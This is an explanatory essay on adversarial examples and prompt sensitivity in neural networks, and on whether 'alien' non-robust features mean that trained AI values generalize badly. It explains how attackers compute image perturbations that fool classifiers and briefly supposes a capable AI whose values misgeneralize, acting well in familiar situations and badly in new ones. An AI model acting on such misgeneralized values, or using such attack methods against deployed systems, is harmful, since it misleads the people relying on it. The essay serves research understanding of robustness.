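# What extreme input sensitivity implies about alien features and the generalization of AI values

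## What is input sensitivity, and what is it said to show?

Input sensitivity is the tendency of a machine-learning model to give a very different output after a small change to its input. Some sensitivity is desirable, since changing a digit in a sum should change the answer. It is troubling when a person would see no reason for the output to change. Researchers have studied such cases in neural networks since Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

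The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then shifted the pixel values up or down by a fixed amount, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to the human eye, but the network now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

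A newer example involves a chat assistant and ordinary text rather than altered images. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, "Is 5+8=13?" It replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." They also tried dozens of wordings of a similar question, 20 times each. The model always answered "No" to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is (2+5)=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?" They found no clear pattern in syntax or formatting that explained the differences.

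Some people conclude from such cases that the model never had the concept. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that even accurate classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels, and compared them to a Potemkin village because they work on ordinary inputs but fail on unusual ones. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raises the same worry that a machine people believe they have trained to recognize birds may have learned "a squiggly alien set" in the space of possible images.

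David Krueger made the 2026 version of the claim in an April blog post, arguing that AI systems seem to possess "alien concepts" and offering adversarial inputs as a main piece of evidence. Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about AI risks, according to his author page at Common Dreams. He wrote that models respond to features of the data that people may find incoherent or be unable to perceive, even when the models otherwise seem to grasp the concept well. He had committed to blogging every day that month and allowed an hour or two for each post, so readers shouldn't expect a worked-out proof.

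His argument was about trust. People infer a great deal from how another person behaves, and he doubted that the same behaviour from an AI system supports the same inferences. The worry extends easily to values. If a system's grasp of "bird" has strange gaps, its grasp of "harm" or "honesty" may have them too, and a very capable system could act well in familiar situations and badly in new ones. This argument about values has several parts, and judging them requires some knowledge of how people build and attack these models.

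### How a classifier learns, and how an attacker searches

A classifier is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable settings, its parameters, usually written θ. It takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Training starts from a collection of inputs with known correct labels y. A loss function measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, which is zero for a perfectly confident right answer and grows without limit as that probability shrinks. The training program works out which small adjustment of each parameter would lower the loss (the gradient), makes the adjustment, moves to the next batch of examples and repeats this a great many times. In the notation of Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial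 Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, training solves

min over θ of loss(θ, x, y),

averaged over the training examples.

That formula doesn't specify which properties of a picture the network should use. A feature here is any property of an input that one can compute as a number, such as how furry an image looks. If using a feature lowers the loss, training pushes the network toward using it, whether or not anyone has ever thought of that feature.

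To find an adversarial example, an attacker runs nearly the same procedure with the roles swapped. The parameters now stay fixed and the input moves. The attacker looks for an alteration δ, within some permitted set Δ, that makes the loss as large as possible:

max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y).

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) has a plain-words version. Take a picture of an airplane, test which direction of change raises the probability of "cat", and give the picture a little push that way. The panda picture took a single push. Goodfellow and colleagues computed, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and moved each by the same amount ε in the harmful direction:

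δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

For the panda, ε was 0.007 on the network's scale of pixel values. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and, after each one, bring the picture back inside the permitted range if it has strayed. In the original method, Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label in advance and looked for the smallest alteration that would produce it. They couldn't solve that problem exactly, so they minimized a weighted sum of the alteration's size and the loss for the chosen label.

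An adversarial example comes from a deliberate search for the worst case. It shows that an input the model gets wrong exists close to one it gets right, but not how often anyone would come across such an input by chance. Ordinary training doesn't guard against these inputs, because it minimizes average loss on data that no adversary has altered. Mądry and colleagues concluded that the result shouldn't be very surprising, since people optimized for one thing and expected to get another with it.

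### From text predictor to assistant

A chat assistant like Haiku starts out as a kind of classifier. In pretraining, developers train a network on an enormous amount of text to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. The labels are the tokens in its vocabulary, and the loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next. The resulting model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

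Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of example prompts with good responses. They assemble that set from many sources, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code, refusing dangerous requests or correcting a user's mistake. Murray and colleagues stress a difficulty here. A model cannot both refuse a request and fulfil it, so it has to learn when each behaviour applies, and the examples rarely spell out the boundary. If the prompts in a coding dataset happen to use unusually formal vocabulary, formal vocabulary may become a signal that the user wants code. (They suspect a cue of this general kind behind Haiku's denials.)

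Many qualities of a good answer are easier to recognize than to demonstrate, which is where reward models come in. Developers show people two answers, A and B, to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train a separate model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. In the standard set-up the probability that a person prefers A is

σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. There are variants. Some developers train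 directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and for mathematics or programming an automatic check can supply the score.

A reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons, just as an image classifier learns from a finite set of photographs, and it too may use any feature that helped it fit the data. If people tended to prefer longer answers, for example, it may reward length. Reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant toward whatever the reward model scores highly. This is the most direct way the argument about image classifiers applies to an assistant's values. "Values" here means lasting tendencies, produced by training, to favour some actions and outcomes over others. Whether an assistant has them is judged by its behaviour, and having them implies nothing about inner experience.

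### Four steps from sensitivity to danger

The inference from a misread panda to a dangerous AI system has four steps:

1. The model is sensitive to a small change, so it relies on some feature that the change altered.
2. The model relies on that feature, and people do not use it for the same judgment, so the feature is alien.
3. Models rely on alien features, so the values that training gives them depend on alien features as well.
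4. Values that depend on alien features will lead to dangerous behaviour.

Each of these can fail while the others hold.

Step 1 has a gap because a model can be sensitive to a feature without relying on it. Reliance means that the model uses a feature because it helped to predict the right answer in training. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, distinguished the two in a debate about image classifiers, and sketched a classifier that is sensitive without relying on anything useful. To illustrate their sketch with made-up numbers, suppose a network computes a score by adding a shape feature, which is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, to 100 times a junk feature that is almost exactly zero in every natural photograph. A positive total means "cat". The junk feature predicts nothing, but training didn't remove it because it did no harm there. An attacker who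 lowers it by 0.02 subtracts 2 from the total, so a cat at +1 becomes a "dog" at −1. The network's extreme sensitivity to the junk feature is a fault in the network, not evidence of a hidden pattern in cats. Engstrom and colleagues think that real adversarial examples often do involve useful features, but grant that faults like this one can also produce them.

A model can also rely on an unintended feature without being sensitive to small changes in its input. Suppose an assistant treats formal vocabulary as a request for code. Changing one word in a long, formal prompt leaves the prompt formal, so the assistant still writes code. A test that made only small changes would find the model stable and miss the unintended cue. Haiku's sums also show this to a small extent, since the denial rate stayed at 100% with a doubled question mark, a doubled equals sign or a lower-case "is". A low sensitivity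 score therefore doesn't show that a model is using the features its developers intended. To establish reliance, an experimenter has to find out whether the feature predicts correct answers on ordinary data and whether the model learned to use it for that reason.

Step 2 can fail because a change too small to see may act on a feature that people know well. An attacker could make a network that relies heavily on fur misclassify a cat by making its fur look imperceptibly less furry. People also use fur to recognize cats. The network would differ from them in how heavily it weighs fur and how finely it measures it, which is a real difference but a much milder one than having a concept nobody else has.

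Step 3 moves from what a model recognizes to what it favours. A colour-blind person confuses certain reds and greens without wanting anything unusual, and a model's odd features might likewise affect only its perception. A reader suggested a similar possibility to Krueger, who called it a good point and knew of no research on the question as phrased. Haiku's denial could be a misfired habit of correcting people, triggered by how the question looked, in a model that otherwise favours true answers. It could also be a sign that training produced something that was never quite a tendency to favour true answers. One strange reply isn't enough to tell which. A value might also draw on many overlapping features, so that a single alien one changes little.

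On step 4, odd values do harm only where they differ from human judgment on something important, in a system powerful enough for the error to matter. They might differ only on inputs that never come up in practice. Those who fear the worst reply that a capable system choosing among many possible plans is itself searching, and could find such inputs much as an attacker finds the altered panda.

If a step in this argument fails, adversarial examples and sensitivity to prompt wording would be poor evidence that trained values will generalize badly. That would not make AI systems safe, because their values might still generalize badly for reasons unrelated to alien features.

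### Three kinds of irrelevant change

All these cases involve a change to the input that should not matter. But a change can be unimportant to people for different reasons, and experiments that look similar often test different kinds of change.

Some changes to an input are imperceptible, meaning that a person comparing the two versions side by side could not tell them apart. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the classic adversarial pair this way, as two inputs that seem identical to the human eye. Other changes go unnoticed, although a person could see them if told where to look. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes modifications so subtle that an observer often "does not even notice" them. Noticing depends on attention as well as eyesight, so the observer might see them after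 a longer look. People notice a third kind of change but rightly ignore it, like the brackets in "Is (2+5)=7?", which anyone who knows arithmetic knows do not affect the answer.

The difference matters most at step 2. If a model responds to brackets, people can already see the feature and have judged it irrelevant. It is alien only in the weak sense that people don't use it for this judgment, and a developer who thinks of it can test for it by typing different inputs. A response to an imperceptible change is better evidence of a feature inaccessible to people, subject to the point about fur. Someone also has to judge when "rightly" applies. That is trivial for brackets around a sum but much harder for the tone of a request for medical advice, since a frightened person and a medical student may deserve different answers to the same question.

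Text offers few imperceptible changes, apart from tricks such as invisible or look-alike characters, so experiments on prompts mostly test changes that people notice and ignore. Experiments on images mostly try to test imperceptible ones. The search procedure only requires that a change belong to a permitted set Δ, and a limit on how much each pixel may change is a stand-in for what people can see. Researchers can choose other sets, such as the small rotations and shifts of the whole picture that Mądry and colleagues mention. These alter many pixel values, and a viewer may well notice and ignore them.

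Attackers seldom need to make their changes imperceptible. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports a search that found no compelling example of a real product or system in which an attacker would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original. Someone who wants to fool a filter can usually make a visible change. Imperceptible changes matter in this dispute because people can't have noticed them and dismissed them.

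## Do adversarial images reveal predictive patterns that people cannot see?

An imperceptible change that flips a classifier's answer may act on a fault in the network, or on a pattern that helps to tell, say, cats from dogs but that nobody has noticed. The best-known evidence for such hidden patterns comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). They trained a network on images whose labels looked wrong to people, and it still did far better than guessing on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

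Their explanation is that photographs contain predictive patterns that people don't see, and that ordinary training leads a classifier to use them just as it uses tails and ears. If that is right, the first two steps of the argument hold for image classifiers.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 for one class (say, cats) and −1 for the other (dogs). They rescale each feature f(x) so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful, to degree ρ, if

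E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E stands for the average over the data. In words, the feature tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. It is robustly useful, to degree γ, if it keeps that tendency when an attacker picks the worst permitted change for every picture:

E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can alter the pictures so that, on average, the feature points to the wrong class.

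For example, suppose a feature averages +0.5 on cats and −0.5 on dogs, which gives it a usefulness of 0.5. If the permitted changes can move it by only 0.1, its usefulness under attack is still 0.4, and it counts as robust. If they can move it by 0.8, its usefulness falls to −0.3, and it counts as non-robust.

The classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sign of the total to choose its answer. Ordinary training sets the weights based only on how useful each feature is, even if the feature is fragile.

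These definitions relate to people only through the choice of Δ. If Δ contains only changes that don't affect human judgments, then people can't be using any feature that those changes reverse, or their judgments would reverse too. Ilyas and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they call non-robust features incomprehensible to humans. They assume that people get no information from the altered pixels, but their experiments don't test this.

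### How thousands of faint cues can outdo one obvious cue

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already used an invented task, simple enough to solve exactly, to show how a pattern can be highly predictive and yet become unreliable after a tiny change to the input. The version below uses slightly different numbers from the paper's.

Each input has one visible feature, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time. It also has 3,072 weak features, the number of pixel values in a 32-by-32 colour image. Each weak feature is random noise with a variance of 1 and a mean of 2/√3072 (about 0.036) times the label. A single weak feature is nearly useless by itself, since its sign matches the label only about 51.4% of the time.

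Averaging them changes the picture. The average is still centred on 0.036 times the label, but the noise largely cancels, and its standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 1/√3072, or about 0.018. The centre now lies two standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. The chance that the average has the right sign is therefore

Pr[N(0.036, 1/3072) > 0] = Pr[N(2, 1) > 0] ≈ 97.7%,

where N(m, v) is a normally distributed number with mean m and variance v. So the pooled noise beats the visible feature. A classifier that weighs both kinds of evidence in the best possible way is right about 99.2% of the time, and anyone who trains for accuracy alone will get something close to it.

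Suppose an attacker shifts every weak feature by about 0.072 against the label. That is a fourteenth of a weak feature's ordinary spread and much too little to flip the visible feature. But the shifts all point the same way, so they don't cancel when the features are averaged. The average is now centred 0.036 on the wrong side and is right only 2.3% of the time. The best combined classifier's accuracy drops from 99.2% to about 9.8%, while a classifier that uses only the visible feature stays at 95%.

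Tsipras and colleagues themselves made the weak features a little stronger, so that their average is over 99% accurate on ordinary inputs and under 1% accurate under attack. They also proved that, in this task, if the visible feature is right 95% of the time, any classifier that is at least 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data wouldn't remove this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

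In this invented world, the fragile classifier works correctly and makes good use of real evidence. Two networks trained separately would also learn the same faint cues, so an attack on one would often work on the other, as researchers observe with real networks. But the example shows only that useful fragile patterns are possible, and experiments are needed to find out whether photographs contain them.

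### Taking the fragile patterns out of the data

Ilyas and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment, mostly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In the first, they tried to remove the fragile patterns from the training photographs.

They began with a network that had gone through adversarial training. In this procedure the training program finds the worst permitted change to each picture, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed picture:

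min over θ of the average of [max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)].

A network trained this way can't lean on features that the attacker can reverse. The researchers then used it to make a replacement for every training picture x. They started from a different picture, chosen at random, and adjusted its pixels for 1,000 steps so that the robust network would respond to it as it did to x. More exactly, they minimized

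‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖,

where x_r is the replacement and g(x) is the list of numbers in the network's last internal layer, from which it computes its answer. The replacement got the label of x. Whatever was left of the starting picture couldn't predict that label on average, because they had chosen it without regard to the label. The predictive features in the new set should therefore be the ones the robust network used.

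For comparison, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The pictures in this "non-robust" set still looked much like their starting pictures, so their labels seemed wrong to people. The researchers trained new networks in the ordinary way on each set and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, with and without an attack. The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

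| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on the original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training on the robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training on the non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples arise partly from the data.

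Later results support this half of their case less well. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used stronger attacks with a different limit, which let each pixel value change by up to 4/255. A network trained on a robustified set kept only 12.4% accuracy. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the robustified set and got a similar result. Their network kept 42.2% accuracy when each pixel value could change by up to 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%.

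Crawford and colleagues also looked into why. They used the network trained on the robustified pictures to make another set by the same method. These looked like the non-robust pictures, with little visible trace of the classes on their labels. Apparently the robustified pictures still contained fragile patterns they were supposed to be free of, and the network had learned them. A set of pictures doesn't determine which features a network will learn from it.

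### Learning from labels that look wrong

The second kind of experiment bears more directly on hidden patterns, and the title of the 2019 paper rests mainly on it. Ilyas and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. It classified 95.3% of new photographs correctly.
2. For each training picture they chose a target class. In one version they drew the target at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, the next class in the list, so that every cat, for instance, got the target "deer".
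3. They altered the picture slightly until the network assigned it to the target class. The alteration could have a size of at most 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values, that comes to about two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image file.
4. They stored the altered picture with the target as its label. A person would see an ordinary cat labelled "deer".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on the stored pictures and tested it on untouched photographs with their true labels.

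They did the same with nine animal classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The new networks achieved these accuracies on the untouched test photographs:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

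Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the nine classes. With random targets, the visible content of a picture is almost unrelated to its label, so the network can learn little except from the alteration. With fixed targets, visible content predicts the label perfectly during training, because every picture of a cat is labeled "deer". A network that learned this rule would label real cats as deer and score close to zero on the test. The 43.7% result is the lowest in the table but the more impressive one, because the network learned enough from the faint alterations to overcome a visible cue that was perfectly reliable in training and completely misleading on the test.

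On test photographs, the fixed-target network named the true class 43.7% of the time. It gave the answer that the visible content had taught, such as "deer" for a cat, 16.2% of the time, and some other answer on the rest. The researchers then ran a control using alterations from an adversarially trained network, which should have few fragile patterns to pass on. The new network trained on these images followed the visible content 65.5% of the time and named the true class only 5.8% of the time. The effect therefore depends on what the first network had learned, not just on the procedure of altering and relabelling images.

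The team also checked transfer between networks by training five different network designs on the fixed-target pictures. The designs that learned most from the pictures were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network. This would be expected if the designs differ in how readily they pick up the same fragile patterns.

Since the test photographs were untouched, the patterns the new networks learned must occur in real photographs and predict their classes. The junk-feature network described earlier couldn't produce this result, because a new network that learned to depend on the junk feature couldn't use it to classify the test photographs.

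Ilyas and colleagues argued that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its answers can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. An explanation that mentions only ears and tails, for example, would leave out some of the features the network used.

### Could visible features have leaked in?

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published comments on the paper, with replies from the same team (as Engstrom and colleagues). The comments are still a good guide to which conclusions the experiment can support.

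Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the alterations might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. The reply gives a simple case. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and is robust because an attacker can move it by only 0.1. Random labels make it useless at first, because half the pictures labelled "cat" show dogs. But the attacker pushes every picture toward its new label, so the feature now averages +0.1 in pictures labelled "cat" and −0.1 in those labelled "dog". A new network could learn from this small difference and then classify real cats and dogs well, using an ordinary, visible feature.

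To measure the leak, Goh trained a linear model on only ten features, taken from a simple classifier whose robustness can be verified by calculation. The model reached 23.5% accuracy on the random-target data. Goh reported this as at least 23.5 of 88 points, since a more complex model might extract more. The 88 seems to be a mistake, because Goh tested on CIFAR-10, where Ilyas and colleagues had 63.3%, and their figure of 87.9% was for the ImageNet classes. If so, the leak is a larger share of the CIFAR-10 result than Goh's fraction suggests. One of the original controls also suggests a leak, since a new network trained on random-target images made with a robust network still reached 25.2%.

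On the fixed-target data, by contrast, Goh's linear model scored 6.81%, below the 10% expected from guessing, so the visible features pushed its predictions toward wrong answers. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-target version to address this concern. A dog labelled "cat" moves from −1 to −0.9 on the feature above, which still clearly indicates a dog. Goh accepted that the fixed-target result is stronger and found it plausible that non-robust features produce most of its 43.7% accuracy. That figure is therefore the better one to cite as evidence of hidden patterns.

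### A gap in the definition

A second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), found a flaw in the definitions. Goh searched among simple linear features for separating trucks from frogs and found none that were both useful and non-robust. The features that captured fine detail were non-robust, but they weren't very useful either. Goh could construct such features in two ways. Combining many non-robust, weakly useful features gave a useful, non-robust one, much as in the example from Tsipras and colleagues. But mixing one useful, robust feature with one useless, non-robust feature also met the definition.

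This second construction is a problem for anyone who reads "useful, non-robust feature" as "hidden pattern". The cat-and-dog network with the junk feature fits it exactly. Its total score is useful but fragile, yet the only predictive part of that score is shape, which people also use.

Engstrom and colleagues conceded the point about the definition but argued that the experiment's result still held. If the original network had relied on mixtures of useful and useless features, the alterations would have flipped only the useless part. The useful part would have kept its original value under the wrong label, so the new network would have learned the wrong association and failed the test. It passed, so the features must contain something predictive that the alterations can flip. Goh had already noticed that the experiment, unlike the definition, distinguishes such features from the mixtures,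 and called a better definition an open problem.

The same reasoning partly answers the objection that a network might use a familiar property, such as fur, and merely measure it more finely than people do. An imperceptible alteration removes almost none of a cat's fur, so if ordinary furriness were the only pattern involved, the new network would learn to associate cat fur with the wrong class. But the hidden pattern could still be some fine component of fur texture that people can't pick out by itself. Whether to call this an alien feature is partly a matter of definition, but it is certainly less alien than a pattern unrelated to anything a person would notice about a cat.

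### Is the second network only copying the first?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, gave a more deflating explanation. The wrong labels come from a trained network, so they carry information about it, and a second network trained on them can recover part of what the first one learned. Machine-learning researchers call this distillation, though they normally do it on purpose, by training the second network to imitate the first one's outputs.

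Wallace showed that a network can learn to classify photographs from wrongly labelled ones, even without adversarial alterations. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, until it reached 63.1% accuracy on the test photographs, and had it label all 50,000 training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 pictures it had labelled wrongly, along with those wrong labels. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

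Wallace used a network that recognized handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels then recognized handwritten digits with 91% accuracy.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that distillation was happening but denied that it undercut their conclusion. The new networks could have different designs from the original, so they weren't copying its parameters. They were learning features from it, and could do well on real photographs only if those features were predictive there. Engstrom and colleagues also pointed to a set of adversarial examples in Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). The original network classified every example as labeled, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful.

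The reply by Engstrom and colleagues successfully defends the claim that the features are real, but Wallace's result calls for some care about whether people can see them. To explain how a network could learn from another network's ordinary mistakes, Engstrom and colleagues imagined a classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on such errors would learn the same association, which often gives the right answer. People can see a green background, so a network's ability to learn from labels that look wrong doesn't prove in general that the patterns are invisible. In the fixed-target experiment, the evidence for invisibility is that the alterations were tiny and the visible content would have misled the network.

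### Invisible patterns without an attacker

Simpler evidence that networks can use patterns people cannot see comes from experiments without adversarial search. A high-pass filter removes the smooth areas and broad shapes from a photograph and keeps only rapid variation between neighbouring pixels. After an extreme high-pass filter, photographs look plain grey to people. Networks trained and tested on these pictures still reached 50% accuracy on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1%.

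This result came up in the Distill debate as part of a broader criticism that adversarial examples are one case of the well-known problem of models relying on superficial regularities and failing when those regularities change. On this view, researchers should test many kinds of change instead of concentrating on tiny worst-case alterations. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their experiments allowed only a very small subset of the changes that matter. They also welcomed the filter result, since more kinds of useful but incomprehensible features would support their thesis.

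The grey pictures support a mild form of the thesis that networks use predictive patterns people cannot see. The information in them is invisible mainly because the contrast is low. When the pixel values are rescaled, a person can see fine edges and textures. So some of the patterns that networks use and people miss are ones that people could learn to see with the right tools.

### Do other kinds of training use the same patterns?

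Ilyas and colleagues studied supervised learning, in which people label every picture. Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are also useful in other kinds of learning. They reasoned that a truly useful feature, like the ones humans use, should help in many kinds. A feature that helps in only one might resemble a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to training pictures so that a network will link it to a class.

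They used three self-supervised methods, which learn from pictures without human labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal descriptions to two altered copies of the same picture.
- Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion models learn to restore pictures after someone has added noise.

Li and colleagues trained networks on the robustified and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, using each self-supervised method and ordinary supervised learning. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal representation of the images and divided its accuracy by what the same method achieved with the original photographs. The lowest ratio across all the methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features.

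Similarly, adversarial examples made for one supervised network usually fooled supervised networks of other designs but rarely fooled networks trained by another method, even ones with the same design. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", which work within one way of learning, and denied that they are real features.

That last step goes too far, because a pattern that predicts the class of a new photograph is real enough for the network that uses it, and the argument about alien features is about networks that use patterns people don't. The test also put non-robust features at a disadvantage. Each picture in the non-robust set visibly shows one class, but its label matches a faint pattern from another. A self-supervised network trains without labels, so nothing in its training favors the faint pattern over the obvious object. Li and colleagues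 didn't test the fixed-target pictures, which provide the strongest evidence from 2019.

But their result does limit how far one can extend the original finding. The three self-supervised methods had non-robust features of their own, and these didn't carry over to other methods either. They should have if fragile features were patterns in the world that any good learner would find. The features a network learns seem to depend heavily on its training objective. This matters for chat assistants, which are also pretrained without human labels. One would have to test whether such a model has counterparts to the fragile features of a supervised image classifier, because one can't assume either answer.

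### What the 2026 experiments add

Crawford and colleagues repeated the mislabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and replicated the central result, though with somewhat lower accuracy. They got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. The fixed-target result is ten points below the original but still more than three times chance.

They also tried to estimate how often adversarial examples use such features. For each network under attack, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting points. If an alteration also changes the other networks' answers, it probably acts on a pattern in the data that all of them learned. If it has little effect on them, it probably exploits a flaw peculiar to one network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

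The answer depended on the strength of the attack. When each pixel value could move by only 1/255, 64% of the successful alterations had almost no effect on the other networks. That share fell to 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Very small alterations thus tend to exploit one network's faults, while larger ones mostly exploit features the networks share. The measure is imperfect because networks of the same design might share faults as well as features, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds of alteration. Still, the smallest alterations, which people tend to find the most uncanny, are the least likely to reveal a hidden pattern in the data.

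In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) applied the random-target procedure to five sets of small medical images, including tissue slides and chest X-rays. On the tissue slides, a network trained only on altered, apparently mislabelled images reached 59% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. On the X-rays, where the task was to say whether the patient had pneumonia, accuracy was 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. They didn't run the fixed-target version, so Goh's objection applies and some of this accuracy may come from visible features.

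Mouton and colleagues also tested how useful the fragile patterns are in practice. On ordinary test images of tissue, a normally trained network scored 88.6% and an adversarially trained one 76.1%. A hospital that chose the second network for its more human-like features would lose 12.5 percentage points of accuracy on such images. But when the researchers degraded the images with blur, noise, compression and similar defects, the normal network scored 24.9% and the adversarially trained one 45.8%. The adversarially trained networks did better on degraded images in four of the five sets.

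So the patterns that helped on familiar data seem to have hurt when the data changed, even without an attack. Mouton and colleagues caution that the image defects they used were artificial, and that training the normal networks on degraded images might have narrowed the gap. Adversarial training also doesn't protect against every change. In earlier work on everyday photographs, it cut accuracy on pictures with simulated fog from 85.7% to 55.3%.

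*Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a group of unaltered standard test photographs on which adversarially trained networks do better than normal ones. It attributes the normal networks' errors to non-robust features that happen to indicate the wrong class. The same thing happens in the example from Tsipras and colleagues whenever the average of the weak features falls, by chance, on the wrong side of zero. A classifier that relies on those features will then sometimes get an input wrong even though the visible feature is right, and a person looking at the input would not know why.

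## Can extreme sensitivity arise without any alien feature?

The relabelling experiments show that some adversarial alterations carry patterns that predict the class of real photographs. Other alterations carry no such patterns, as in the pictures Nakkiran built, which fool one network nearly every time but don't help a second network learn anything useful. These alterations seem to exploit a fault in the first network rather than a pattern in real photographs.

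### Attacks that teach nothing

An ordinary attack follows the gradient toward a target class, and along the way it tends to pick up whatever is typical of that class. Nakkiran's example is a picture of a dog that an attacker wants a network to call a plane. Planes usually appear against blue sky, so the attack may make the picture slightly bluer, and a new network could learn from the blue. To keep such traces out, he trained ten more networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. He then searched for an alteration δ that makes this sum small:

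loss(f, x + δ, target class) + average over the ten of loss(f_i, x + δ, true class).

The first term pushes the attacked network f toward the wrong answer. The second penalizes any change that moves the other ten networks, f_1 to f_10, away from the right answer. The attack therefore has to rely on whatever is peculiar to f.

Nakkiran tested the alterations on newly trained networks that had not been used in the search. He also repeated the fixed-target experiment, in which every altered cat image is labeled "deer" and a new network is trained on the relabeled images.

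| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Retrained network names the true class | Retrained network follows the visible content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, each pixel value within 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, total size within 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

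His attack fools the network it targets about as often as the ordinary attack does, but it almost never fools other networks. Networks retrained on his pictures scored well below the 10% expected from guessing, because they had learned the visible rule (cats are labeled "deer") and applied it to real cats.

The second term may confound this result, because it rewards the attacker for making a cat look more like a cat to the other ten networks. That would strengthen the misleading rule and might mask a faint useful signal. Crawford and colleagues avoided this problem in another version, which used the same construction but drew the target labels at random, so that no visible rule could compete. The new network reached 11.3%, about what guessing gives, compared with 62.0% for ordinary attacks. These alterations therefore seem to contain almost nothing to learn.

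### Black and white squares

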